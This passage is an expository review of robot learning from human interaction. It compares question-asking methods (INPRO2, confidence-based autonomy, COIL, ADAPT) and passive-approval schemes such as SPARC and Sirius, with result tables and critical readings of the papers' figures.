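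Most of the time, the robot learns without asking. In each new image, it treats the area with the highest confidence as the face, stores the areas closest to it as further examples of the face, and stores distant areas as background. If it picks the wrong area, it stores wrong examples and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. To limit this, it asks the user for help when its confidence falls within a band around 0.5, such as 0.4 to 0.6. If the user answers "yes", it adds the image to its model as an example of the face. If the user answers "no", it adds the image as an example of something else.

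Ferrer and colleagues recorded two image sequences of each of six people. The robot learned from one sequence and was tested on the other. The score in the table is the value at which precision (the share of reported faces that are correct) equals recall (the share of faces the robot finds).

| How the robot learned | Training images a person helped with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From the first image only | None | 55.8% |
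| From its own predictions | None | 74.8% |
| Own predictions and questions, band 0.05 wide | 4.7% | 76.3% |
| The same, band 0.1 wide | 9.5% | 76.5% |
| The same, band 0.2 wide | 16.3% | 79.4% |
| The same, band 0.3 wide | 25.7% | 82.1% |

The robot's score rose by 19 percentage points when it learned from its own predictions, and by up to 7 more when it also asked questions. Ferrer and colleagues consider answering these questions very little human effort. But the robot processed about five images a second, so in a live conversation the widest band would mean more than one question a second, and even the narrowest would mean about one every four seconds.

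They also write in their introduction that the robot asks when a new image is very different from the face it has learned, but the rule they describe later doesn't do this. An image that looks nothing like the stored face gets a confidence near zero, so the robot classifies it as background without asking. If the person put on a hat and sunglasses, the robot might ask if her appearance changed slightly but not if it changed a lot.

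### A robot that asks about shortcuts

In *User Interactions and Negative Examples to Improve the Learning of Semantic Rules*, Suárez-Hernández, Andriella and colleagues describe INPRO2, a system that lets therapists teach a robot new board exercises for people with dementia and other cognitive impairments. In one exercise, the patient has to move odd numbers to the right-hand column and even numbers to the top row, one cell at a time. The therapist demonstrates this on an electronic board that sends the robot each number's position.

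The robot stores each rule as the conditions for a move and the changes it makes. Its first rules are very strict. For example, one rule lets the number 113 move from C3 to D3 if D3 is empty. When the robot sees similar moves, it merges their rules and drops the conditions they don't share. In a session that Suárez-Hernández and colleagues recorded, the therapist moved 113 right and 1722 up, and the robot merged these moves into a rule that allowed any number to move to any empty cell.

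At the end of the first round, the robot also learned the goal, which at that stage was 113 in E3 and 1722 in C4. In the second round, the therapist moved 113 from B2 to C2. The robot's rules would have let 113 go straight to E3, so the robot asked whether that move would have been allowed. The therapist said no. The robot stored the jump as a forbidden move, split the general rule and regrouped the earlier moves so that no rule allowed the jump. It now had one rule for moving 113 right and another for moving 1722 up, one cell at a time.

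A "yes" answer would not have changed the rules. The robot asks mainly when it can find a shorter way to the goal than the therapist's, because people who know an exercise seldom take a longer way without a reason. When the therapist's move differs from the planned one but is just as good, the robot asks in 15 per cent of cases.

Suárez-Hernández and colleagues compared this method with asking random questions in 1,000 simulated teaching sessions per exercise. The table shows how many moves the teacher demonstrated and how many questions the robot asked before it learned the exercise.

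| Exercise | Random questions after 15% of moves | A random question after every move, where possible | Planned questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even numbers | 12 moves, 2 questions | 7 moves, 5 questions | 7 moves, 1 question |
| Spelling a word from left to right | 15 moves, 2 questions | 10 moves, 8 questions | 15 moves, 2 questions |
| Capturing tokens, as in Pac-Man | 18 moves, 3 questions | 18 moves, 16 questions | 18 moves, 3 questions |

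Planned questions helped most in the exercise with odd and even numbers, where the robot's mistaken rule created a shortcut. In the spelling exercise, the mistaken rule let the robot place the letters in any order, but this was no faster, so there was no shortcut for the planner to detect. The robot had to ask questions to learn either of these exercises, but it could learn the capturing exercise from demonstrations alone, so all the questions about that one were unnecessary.

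The simulated teacher knew every rule, but a real one might misunderstand a question. The published algorithm has no step for lifting a ban on a move, so a mistaken "no" would permanently rule out something the patient is allowed to do. In *Proactive Learning of Cognitive Exercises with a Social Robot*, Suárez-Hernández, Andriella and colleagues outline a planned study with people to compare planned questions, random questions and a question after every move, and to measure how demanding people found each version. They were still conducting a study of this kind when they published the simulations.

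### Acting above a threshold and asking below it

INPRO2 works for exercises with exact rules. Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, developed a more general method for robots that choose from a fixed list of actions. Before each action, the robot calculates its confidence in the best action, c, and the distance from the current state to the most similar one in its demonstrations, d. It acts on its own only if

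c > τ_conf and d < τ_dist

where τ (tau) stands for a threshold. Otherwise it pauses and asks the teacher which action to take. It adds the answer to its demonstrations, retrains its policy and carries out the action.

The two conditions detect different problems. Confidence is low when the teacher chose different actions in similar states. Distance is large when the robot has seen nothing similar to its current state, and its confidence can still be high then. For example, if the demonstrations form a ring around an empty area, many programs are most confident in the middle of the ring, where they have no examples.

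Chernova and Veloso set the distance threshold at three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour. To set the confidence threshold, the robot trains on some of the demonstrations and tests itself on the rest. The threshold is the average confidence of its mistakes, so three mistakes with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give a threshold of 0.7. The robot recalculates this as it learns and keeps a separate threshold for each boundary between actions, so it can require more confidence for some choices than for others.

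The method was tested on a simulated car that had to weave through slower traffic. The car could stay in its lane or move one lane to the left or right.

| Who chose what to demonstrate | Demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars after training |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, without knowing the car's confidence | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The car, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The car, with thresholds calculated from the data | 504 | 1.9% |
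| The teacher, only by correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| The car by asking and the teacher by correcting | 703 | 0% |

The calculated thresholds halved the number of demonstrations compared with the fixed threshold, and the car crashed less, but it stopped crashing altogether only in the versions with corrections. With corrections alone, the car needed fewer demonstrations than with the full method, but it had 278 collisions while it was learning, compared with 188 when it could also ask. The only teacher was one of the researchers, so the figures don't show how well other people would teach the car.

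### Confident and wrong

The versions without corrections still had a few collisions, mostly because the car moved over too close to another vehicle and touched its bumper. The car was confident about these moves, so it didn't ask.

The vacuuming robot could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it detects the time, the dirt on the carpet and whether anyone is in the room, but not what people are doing. Its owner has shown it 20 times that it should vacuum when people are there. For simplicity, its confidence is the share of similar demonstrations that support an action, and it acts only above a fixed threshold of 0.8. One evening, someone sits down to read. The robot's readings match those from the demonstrations, so the distance between them is zero, its confidence is 20 out of 20, and it starts vacuuming.

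The person reading corrects the robot by showing that it should wait. Its confidence in vacuuming falls to 20 out of 21, or 95 per cent, and the next evening it vacuums again. Its confidence falls to 20 out of 25, or 80 per cent, only after five corrections, and is then no longer above the threshold. The robot then asks the next person it finds in the room. If that person is watching television and tells it to vacuum, its confidence rises to 21 out of 26, or 81 per cent, and it will vacuum without asking the next time it finds someone reading.

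More answers would not help this robot because, like the arm at the table, it lacks the feature it needs. A check like INPRO2's could at least reveal that something is wrong, even when the robot is certain, because it compares the robot's plan with what the person does.

### When a lesson is worth the effort

A confidence threshold also does not account for how often a task will come up again. Suppose a robot is equally unsure how to put away an everyday mug and a fondue set that the family uses once a year. It will ask for a lesson on both, although the user may need longer to teach the lesson on the fondue set than to put the set away.

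Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, give each kind of effort a cost. In one of their settings, teaching the robot a skill costs 100 units, doing a task by hand costs 80, and letting the robot do it costs 10. If a task comes up n times, teaching is cheaper when

100 + 10n < 80n

which is true from the second time onwards. For the fondue set, teaching costs 110 and doing it by hand costs 80. For a mug that the robot will put away five times, teaching costs 150 and doing it by hand costs 400.

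The COIL planner receives the whole list of tasks in advance. For each task, the robot can use a skill it has, ask for a lesson, ask the person to do the task, or ask for a preference, such as which shelf to use. COIL looks for the combination with the lowest total score, which includes penalties for failed tasks and misplaced objects.

### Questions as warehouses

To find this combination, Vats and colleagues treat the problem as one that companies face when they decide where to build warehouses. Each warehouse costs something to open, and each delivery to a shop costs something too. Opening more warehouses makes deliveries cheaper but raises the building costs. The facility location problem is to choose the set of open warehouses, F′, that minimises

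Σ f_i (over every i in F′) + Σ min c_ij (over every shop j, using the cheapest i in F′)

Here f_i is the cost of opening warehouse i, and c_ij is the cost of supplying shop j from it. In the version that COIL uses, a warehouse can supply any number of shops.

| In the warehouse problem | In the robot's problem |
|---|---|
| A shop | A task |
| A warehouse that can supply one shop | Asking the person to do one task |
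| A warehouse that can supply many shops | Asking for a lesson, which can also help with similar tasks later |
| A warehouse that is already open | A skill the robot has already learned |
| The cost of a delivery | The robot's work and the expected cost of its mistakes |

For a skill that the robot learns on task i and uses on task j, the delivery cost is

c_ij = 10 + 100 · (1 − λρ) + 100 · (1 − b)

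The 10 is for the robot's work, and each 100 is a penalty. λ (lambda) is the chance that the robot learns the skill when taught, ρ (rho) is the chance that the skill then works on task j, and b is the chance that the robot has guessed the person's preference correctly. A lesson cannot help with earlier tasks.

### Two mugs and a vase

Suppose the robot has to put away a mug, a vase and another mug, in that order. It knows which shelf each object belongs on and always learns from a lesson, but a skill for one kind of object never works on the other. The options are listed below, with a dash where an option cannot help.

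| Option | Opening cost | First mug | Vase | Second mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person to do the first mug | 80 | 0 | – | – |
| Ask the person to do the vase | 80 | – | 0 | – |
| Ask the person to do the second mug | 80 | – | – | 0 |
| Ask for a lesson on the first mug | 100 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| Ask for a lesson on the vase | 100 | – | 10 | 110 |
| Ask for a lesson on the second mug | 100 | – | – | 10 |

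COIL repeatedly chooses the option with the lowest cost per task. A lesson on the first mug can cover both mugs for 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, or 60 per task, so COIL chooses it over asking the person, which costs 80 per task. For the vase, asking the person costs 80, while a separate lesson or using the mug skill would each cost 110, so COIL asks the person. The total is 200, compared with 240 if the person did everything and 230 if the robot had lessons on both kinds of object.

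In this example the method finds the best possible plan. It doesn't guarantee that, but there is a limit to how much worse its plan can be, and on long lists it is much faster than an exact search. Vats and colleagues found that its plans were close to the best in practice.

Now suppose the robot doesn't know which of two shelves each object belongs on, and asking costs 20. If it guesses, it has a 50 per cent chance of a penalty of 100 each time, so each mug costs 60 on average instead of 10. The lesson and both mugs would then cost 220, compared with 160 if the person put the mugs away. The cheapest plan without asking is to leave all three objects to the person, for 240. COIL also calculates a plan for each possible answer about the mugs. With either answer, the total would be 220, including the question, so COIL asks.

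COIL doesn't ask about the vase, because the person will put it away whatever the answer is. A robot that asked whenever its confidence was below 0.8 would ask about the vase too. If it then planned its lessons as well as COIL does, its total would be 240. If it also asked for a lesson on everything it couldn't do, its total would be 270.

### Tests against a threshold of 0.8

Vats and colleagues compared COIL with both of these kinds of robot. Their version of Chernova and Veloso's method, which they call CBA, asks for a preference or a lesson whenever its confidence is below 0.8. C-ADL plans ahead which skills to learn but asks about preferences when its confidence is below the same threshold. In a simulated grid, the robot had to deliver 15 objects of up to nine kinds. The table gives the average total cost over 30 sequences.

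| Cost of a lesson | COIL | C-ADL | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 631 | 631 | 631 |
| 100 | 840 | 893 | 974 |
| 200 | 1,158 | 1,200 | 1,661 |

The costs in the first row are the same because a lesson, a question about a preference and the robot's work add up to 50 + 20 + 10 = 80, which is also the cost of the person doing the task once. At higher lesson costs, COIL's total cost was 14 and 30 per cent lower than CBA's. Its advantage over C-ADL was smaller, and at a lesson cost of 200 it was not statistically significant.

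Some of the advantage over CBA may come from how Vats and colleagues implemented CBA. They used one fixed threshold, and their description of CBA does not include corrections by the teacher. Chernova and Veloso's car did better with calculated thresholds and with corrections.

The plan with the lowest cost can also leave the robot doing very little. When a lesson cost 200, an object had to appear at least four times before teaching lowered the total cost. Few objects appeared that often, so under COIL's plans the person handled an average of 13.2 of the 15 objects. Someone who bought a robot to avoid such work might prefer to spend more time teaching it, especially if it will do the same tasks for years. The result depends heavily on the costs, which Vats and colleagues chose with the help of earlier research but did not measure in the people who would use the robot.

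COIL also adapts when lessons fail by updating λ, its estimate of the chance that a lesson will succeed, after each one. In the two-mug example, once the shelf is known, a lesson is worthwhile only if λ is above 80 per cent. In a simulation with 30 objects of seven kinds, the mugs were too wide for the robot's gripper, and COIL soon left them to the person. When the cost of a lesson was set at 100, COIL's average cost was 1,722, compared with 1,940 for a version that didn't adapt and 1,990 for C-ADL.

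Finally, a real robot arm sorted objects from a conveyor belt, with 20 objects in each of five sequences. In the four sequences where every lesson worked, COIL's average cost was 870, 19 per cent lower than C-ADL's 1,075, although Vats and colleagues report a reduction of 23 per cent. COIL asked about preferences 1.5 times per sequence and C-ADL 14 times. The person again sorted more objects under COIL, about 12 instead of 10. In the fifth sequence, the robot could not learn to pick up a shiny white mug. C-ADL kept asking for lessons on it, while COIL stopped asking and left all the mugs to the person. A trained program gave the demonstrations, so no person received the repeated requests.

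COIL needs the list of tasks beforehand and assumes that preferences don't change. These conditions are more realistic for a factory shift than for a home, where a robot would have to estimate from past weeks how often each task will come up.

A threshold can also make a robot's requests for help more predictable. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compares thresholds with a learned rule that predicts whether human help would be useful. The learned rule did better in simulation, and it reduced supervisors' workload in a study with a physical robot. But people trusted the robot about equally under both rules, and slightly more with the threshold. This is probably because the threshold triggered alerts at predictable moments, such as when the robot stopped moving, and people could see what was wrong.

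### Training a language model to ask

COIL's designers gave it a list of possible preferences for each object, but nobody has written a list of everything that might matter to someone who asks a robot for "an omelette for breakfast". A language model can generate possible preferences, but it tends to assume which ones the person has instead of asking.

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this problem with eight breakfast tasks and 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, of which five or six apply to a typical task. A user might want oat milk, or want the cereal poured before the milk. The robot exists only in a text simulation, where it types actions such as opening a cabinet or cracking an egg. It can also ask any question, and a language model that knows the user's preferences answers. A program then checks whether the breakfast meets those preferences.

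The researchers also developed a training method, Reflection-DPO, which uses two copies of a language model: a teacher that is given the user's preferences and a student that is not. Suppose the student serves plain cereal, but the teacher would add almonds in the same situation. Training the student to add almonds would be a mistake, since the next user may not want them. Instead, the student receives both actions and must write a question that would have helped it predict the teacher's, such as whether the user wants any toppings.

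The method then measures how useful the question is:

Δ = P(teacher's action | question, history) − P(teacher's action | history)

In an invented example, if the question raises the student's probability of adding almonds from 5 to 40 per cent, Δ is 0.35. If Δ is above a set limit, the question becomes the preferred response in the training data, and serving plain cereal becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, the teacher's action becomes the preferred response. If the student assigns that action too low a probability, however, the method discards the example. About 37 per cent of the roughly 5,000 training examples taught the student to ask a question. The final step, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred responses more probable without changing the model too much.

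The table shows the results for simulated users who did not appear in the training data.

| Version of the model | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, free to ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct, which writes down its reasoning between actions | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained with Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
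| The teacher, which knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The trained model satisfied a share of preferences 8.6 percentage points higher than the untrained model and 6.1 points higher than ReAct, but it asked about four times as many questions. Asking before every action raised the share by another 7.9 points but required 13 more questions. Many of these were wasted on things the robot could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

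A version trained to copy the teacher's actions, without the step that writes questions, satisfied only 16.5 per cent of preferences, fewer than the model that never asked. The teacher's actions were right for its users because it had access to their preferences. The student learned to copy those actions without finding out what its own user wanted.

Even the teacher missed about a third of the preferences, partly because it made cooking mistakes. For example, it might fetch the butter and toast the bread but not butter the toast, and the test would count any preference about buttered toast as violated. All the versions used Llama 3.1 70B, an old model by October 2026, so newer models would probably cook better and might also ask better questions without special training.

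The training did not penalise the model for asking questions, and the trained model asked four or five more questions than there were relevant preferences. A real user might be less patient than a simulated one when asked ten questions before breakfast. The model also remembered nothing from earlier conversations, so a person who wanted oat milk on Monday would have to say so again on Tuesday. Patel and colleagues suggest that learning from earlier conversations with the same user would reduce the number of questions.

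*PACT* (2026) tested robots that can use what happened on previous days, in simulations lasting several days. Robots that could ask questions generally understood the person's intentions and tasks better than robots that never asked. Asking helped when the robot could not work out what to do from what it saw and remembered, but asking more questions did not necessarily make it more effective. The people in this study were also simulated.

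### What the person decides by answering

In nearly all of these questions, the robot asks only for information. The therapist who taught INPRO2 said only that 113 could not jump to E3, and the robot made two rules from her answer without her approval. On the conveyor belt, COIL applied an answer about one object to others in the same category, such as kitchen items, without checking that the user agreed. Someone who chose a bin for the mug may have had no opinion about the other kitchen items.

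Only Tibi asked the user to approve adding a particular example to its model. When she confirmed that her face was in the rectangle, the robot learned from that image as an example of her face. If she said "no", the robot still learned from the image as an example of something else, so she could not keep it out of the model. She also had no chance to compare the robot's recognition before and after it learned from the image, unlike the people in a later case that compares approval with automatic adoption.

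Of these systems, INPRO2 could probably add a request for approval most easily, because its rules are short enough to read aloud. If the robot had said "113 moves one cell to the right", the therapist might have noticed that it had learned a rule about one number instead of all odd numbers.

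## A classroom robot whose teacher can cancel each action

A robot with a question usually has to wait for the answer. It can avoid the wait through passive approval, in which an action or update takes effect unless a person stops it in time. For example, a vacuuming robot might tell someone who is reading, "I'll start in ten seconds". If she says nothing, the robot starts, and it may also learn from her silence that she doesn't mind.

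SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) uses passive approval both to control a robot and to train it. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of SPARC in two primary schools in Plymouth. A small humanoid robot helped children with a touchscreen game about food webs, in which they kept ten animals alive by moving them to their food. The robot's teacher, a doctoral student in psychology, sat out of the child's view with a tablet.

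### How SPARC works

1. At first the robot has learned nothing, and the teacher operates it. She might have it move the mouse towards the wheat as a hint. She also marks on the tablet which items on the screen were relevant to her choice.
2. The robot stores the action together with the relevant measurements, such as the distance between the mouse and the wheat. Twice a second, it compares the current situation with its stored examples and estimates how good each action would be. If the best estimate is high enough, it proposes that action on the tablet.
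3. The teacher can confirm the proposal, which the robot stores with a reward of 1, or refuse it, which gives a reward of −1. She can also choose a different action. The robot then carries out her choice and learns only from that.
4. If she does nothing, the robot carries out its proposal after a short delay and treats it as acceptable.

The marks in the first step show the robot part of the context in which a lesson applies, which the first Nest thermostat could not learn from its users. They also let the robot ignore most of its 210 inputs when it compares situations. The teacher should have to do less as the proposals improve.

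### Part of a session

The table shows some events from the first half-minute of play with the 23rd of the 25 children who trained the robot.

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.9 | The child feeds a fly to the frog |
| 6.6 | The robot proposes congratulating the child |
| 7.6 | The teacher selects "wait" |
| 8.0 | The child feeds an apple to the fly |
| 9.1 | The teacher has the robot congratulate the child |
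| 14.6 | The robot proposes encouragement |
| 16.9 | The teacher confirms it |
| 20.6 | The robot proposes congratulations |
| 23.3 | The bird dies, after the snake and the eagle have fed on it |
| 23.4 | The teacher has the robot move the dragonfly towards the fly instead |

The teacher's third decision kept the robot from congratulating the child just as an animal died. Her first decision is harder to interpret, because she cancelled the congratulations and then chose them herself a second and a half later. She may have objected only to the timing.

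Over the whole minute, the robot made eight proposals. The teacher confirmed two, replaced two and answered the other four with "wait". She took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds to respond. Although the robot had trained with 22 children by then, she responded to every proposal before it could go ahead automatically.

### Seventy-five children and one teacher

Senft and colleagues divided 75 children aged 8 to 10 into three groups of 25. One group played with a passive robot that only gave instructions. The second played with the supervised robot while the teacher trained it. The third played with an autonomous robot that used what it had learned from the teacher. Each child played four rounds and took three tests on what the animals eat.

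The robot could choose among 655 actions, such as moving a particular animal closer to a particular food, pointing at an item, reminding the child of the rules or offering praise. Its 210 inputs included each animal's energy, the distances between items and the time since the child last touched something. Training took a little over three hours in total.

| What the researchers expected | What they found |
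|---|---|
| The autonomous robot uses only actions the teacher demonstrated, and uses each type equally often | It used only demonstrated actions, but the frequency differed for four of the five types they compared |
| It times its actions as the teacher did | They found no difference in timing for any of the five types |
| Children find more correct links between animals and food with either active robot than with the passive one | They did, and the two active robots did not differ |
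| Children keep the animals alive longer with either active robot | They did with the supervised robot; the result for the autonomous one was inconclusive |
| Children learn more with either active robot | They did not |
| The teacher has less to do over time | The number of her inputs stayed about the same |

The robot's timing is the strongest evidence that it learned something about how to teach. The time since the child last fed an animal differed between actions such as congratulations and hints, and the autonomous robot reproduced this pattern.

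In the tests, children closed 12 per cent of the gap in their knowledge with the passive robot, 11 per cent with the supervised one and 14 per cent with the autonomous one. The statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that the groups did not differ. The active robots helped children explore the game, but this didn't show in their test results.

Senft and colleagues also note that they compared the learned behaviour only with doing nothing. A robot that gave hints and praise at random might have done as well. A later study with a fitness instructor addressed part of this problem. According to *LEADOR* (2021), a paper on designing social robots with their future users, a robot the instructor taught through SPARC behaved better on its own than one that followed rules based on expert advice.

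### Why the teacher did not do less

The teacher's diary shows that she changed how she treated the proposals. During the first three sessions she paid them little attention and cancelled nearly everything to be safe. From about the fourth session she considered more of them, though she found the robot "a bit overwhelming". At about the twelfth she began to trust it, but never completely. In session 13 she noted that it "was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them".

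She felt the work had become easier, and she sometimes typed notes on a laptop during a session. However, the numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she refused and actions she started herself showed no significant trend. Senft and colleagues attribute this mainly to the robot proposing actions so often that she sometimes had no time to judge them. The study had only one teacher, so it is unclear whether other teachers would have let more proposals through.

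The diary also suggests that her refusals may be unreliable evidence of which proposals were wrong. In session 6, she held back proposals to slow the game down. A robot that counts every refusal as −1 would learn that these proposals were wrong, even if the only problem was that they came too often.

### Silence instead of praise

An earlier experiment shows why researchers might want to count silence as approval. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) had 40 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Each person taught it three times with SPARC and three times with interactive reinforcement learning, in which the person rewards or punishes the robot after it acts. With the second method, people could also direct the robot's attention to an object, but they could not choose every action.

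In this version of SPARC, the robot looked at the object it intended to use and gave the person two seconds to choose something else. An uncorrected action received a reward of 0.25, and one the person chose as a correction received 0.5.

| | SPARC | Interactive reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Median teaching time in the first session, for people who started with this method | 9.0 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
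| Average workload rating, for people who started with this method | 9.0 | 12.9 |
| People who preferred it | 38 of 40 | The other two did not choose SPARC |

In 79 of the 120 sessions with SPARC, the robot learned to bake the cake. With interactive reinforcement learning, only five of the 40 people ever succeeded. Senft and colleagues think this was largely because people did not reward correct actions consistently. With SPARC, a forgotten reward does no harm, because the robot already treats the lack of an objection as approval.

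The comparison was not entirely fair to the older method. Only one of 13 people failed in the study that introduced it, but those participants knew more about machine learning. The 2017 team also had to rebuild the software without the original code. People had more control with SPARC, too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding silence.

Senft and colleagues acknowledge the main risk. If the teacher is distracted or reacts too late, the robot reinforces a mistake, and she has to correct it later. How much correcting this takes depends on the rewards. Suppose each reward moves the robot's estimate for an action a tenth of the way towards that reward, starting from zero, and ignore the value of later steps. After five missed mistakes, the estimate for the wrong action is

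0.25 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.10

Each correction raises the estimate for the right action, first to 0.05, then to 0.095, then to 0.136. The wrong action's estimate stays the same, because this version doesn't punish an action that the teacher replaces. The robot chooses the action with the highest estimate, so the teacher has to correct it three times before it chooses the right one.

### What silence can mean

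A teacher who does nothing may agree with the robot, but she may also be looking elsewhere or still deciding. In the classroom log, the teacher took 2.8 seconds to replace the congratulations the robot had proposed while the bird was dying. With the baking experiment's two-second limit, the robot would have congratulated the child before the teacher reacted.

The teacher may also be waiting to see what happens. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. One experienced participant deliberately gave the robot time to explore before stepping in.

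*MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, also models how a person's decision to intervene depends on their prediction of what the robot will do, which may be wrong, and on the effort of intervening. For example, someone may let a slightly clumsy movement pass because correcting it isn't worth the effort.

We can calculate the effect of a teacher's inattention with invented figures. Suppose half of a robot's proposals are good. When the teacher is watching, she cancels 95 per cent of the bad ones and 5 per cent of the good ones. When she isn't watching, she cancels nothing.

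| How often she watches | Chance that a proposal was good if she did nothing | Chance that it was good if she cancelled it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 95% | 5% |
| Half the time | 65% | 5% |
| Never | 50% | She cancels nothing |

If the teacher watches only half the time, her silence loses most of its value as evidence of approval, but a cancellation is as informative as before because she can only cancel actions she has noticed. A robot should therefore usually learn more from an objection than from silence, and less from silence when the person seems busy. The redesigned Nest thermostat counted a lack of interaction as satisfaction, which is unreliable for the same reason.

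The teacher's diary shows that objections are not fully reliable either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned. When they corrected the robot, their action was better than its own in only about 52 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the person and task. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as guidance that the robot may depart from.

### People correct a good robot sooner

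Even when people are paying attention, whether they correct a robot may depend on how well it has done so far. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that a person who doesn't intervene approves of what the robot is doing. Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and they pushed it towards the right hole whenever they saw fit. They believed it was learning from them, but its movements were planned in advance.

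For half the participants, the robot would have succeeded by itself in 75 per cent of its 64 attempts, and for the other half, in 25 per cent. The researchers also varied how it moved. Predictable motion took an efficient path, legible motion made the robot's goal obvious early, and illegible motion first headed towards the wrong holes.

When the motion was legible or predictable, people corrected the better robot earlier than the worse one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better robot more. With legible motion, people corrected the better robot after an average of 13.6 seconds, with 16 per cent of its path left, and the worse one after 14.8 seconds, with 4 per cent left. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If a poor robot counted everything it did before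 the push as approved, that would include almost all of a bad movement.

The paper's other main result is doubtful. It reports that people failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the worse robot's failures and 2.8 per cent of the better one's, which would mean that people let a poor robot's failures pass surprisingly often. But these rates don't fit the number of corrections the paper lists. The worse robot made 1,920 attempts, of which 1,440 would have failed. People corrected 1,411 of the attempts and left 509 uncorrected. If they had missed 11.3 per cent of the failures, about 163 of those 509 attempts, or 32 per cent, would have been failures. The paper gives that share as 4.1 per cent.

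The figures agree much better if the paper has swapped the labels of the two measures. People would then have missed 4.1 per cent of the worse robot's failures, about 59, and 7.1 per cent of the better robot's, which fits what the researchers originally expected. The paper advises against reading silence as endorsement when a robot is highly competent, but with the labels swapped, silence would be less reliable for the worse robot. Failures would make up 11.6 per cent of its uncorrected attempts, compared with about 3 per cent for the better robot.

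The timing results don't depend on these labels. More legible motion did not significantly affect how accurately people judged which attempts needed correcting. In both groups, people had little to do except watch the robot, and they expected a bonus for each success, so they probably missed fewer mistakes than a busy teacher would.

### Giving less weight to silence

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system for robot arms. Sirius learns both when a person intervenes and when she doesn't, but treats the two cases differently. The robot starts with 30 to 80 demonstrations and then works while a person watches. She doesn't see its actions before it takes them. If a gear gets stuck, for example, she takes over with a hand controller and returns control once the robot can continue.

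Sirius sorts what it records into four kinds of data and gives each kind a weight:

weight = share of the data used for training / share of the data recorded

Interventions always make up half the training data. The robot's last 15 actions before each intervention get no weight, because the robot was probably already making the mistake during the roughly two seconds the operator took to react. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. The recorded shares here are invented.

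| Kind of data | Share recorded | Share used for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Robot actions with no intervention soon after | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |
| The last 15 robot actions before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Each second of intervention counts about nine times as much here as a second in which the person let the robot work. But in simulation, the robot did worse when interventions made up more than half of the training data, perhaps because the examples became less varied. Discarding the two seconds before an intervention helped, though the arm study suggests that two seconds may be too few when a person waits longer before interrupting a robot that performs poorly.

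Sirius works in rounds: while the robot uses one policy, the software trains the next on everything recorded so far. Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on four tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They report success rates 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real robots than with an earlier method that also emphasised interventions. When they limited the memory to 500 recordings and discarded those with the fewest interventions first, the robot did at least as well as with the full record.

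The operator controlled the robot for a smaller share of the time in each successive round, whereas the number of the classroom teacher's inputs did not fall. However, this measure leaves out the effort of monitoring the robot, which the operator still had to do constantly. Each task also had only one operator.

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes robots that learn while they drive instead of in rounds. They check for an intervention five times a second and store steps with an intervention separately from steps without one. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines a more basic problem, that many behaviours may avoid interventions without completing the task. A classroom robot that never proposed an action, for example, would never have one cancelled. The paper finds that a method based only on avoiding interventions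 works well when they are informative but gets worse as they become less so. It proposes an alternative, RIFT, which also aims to improve task performance.

### What the teacher does not see

In SPARC, the teacher judges one action at a time. She does not see the policy that will choose the robot's actions after she leaves.

A robot may be right to congratulate a child each time the teacher allows it, and still do so too often or too rarely over a session. In the classroom study, the autonomous robot used four types of action at different rates from the supervised robot, although it timed them similarly. The teacher could not have noticed this difference by looking at the next proposal. Senft and colleagues suspect that the learning method caused it, because the robot relies on some stored examples much more often than on others.

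The teacher's veto also disappeared when the robot became autonomous. The researchers replaced her tablet with a program that accepted every proposal after a short delay. The robot then carried out proposals she might have refused, and the lack of a veto was no longer evidence that an action was suitable. During training, the robot's actions had depended on both its policy and the teacher's judgement, so a good session did not show that the policy was good enough alone.

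Teachers can compensate if they think ahead. *LEADOR* describes a teacher who noticed that her robot seldom started certain actions, so she used them more towards the end of training so that it would do them often enough later. These demonstrations may have been better for the robot's future policy than for the person in front of it. In the baking experiment, 15 of the 40 people let the robot complete the whole task without giving it a command before they declared it ready. Their silence was more informative than usual because they were deliberately testing the robot.

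A test like this works well for baking a cake in a simulated kitchen that always starts the same way. The classroom robot would need tests with many children who play differently, and after each update someone would have to judge whether the whole policy had improved.

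## Can users tell whether an update helped?

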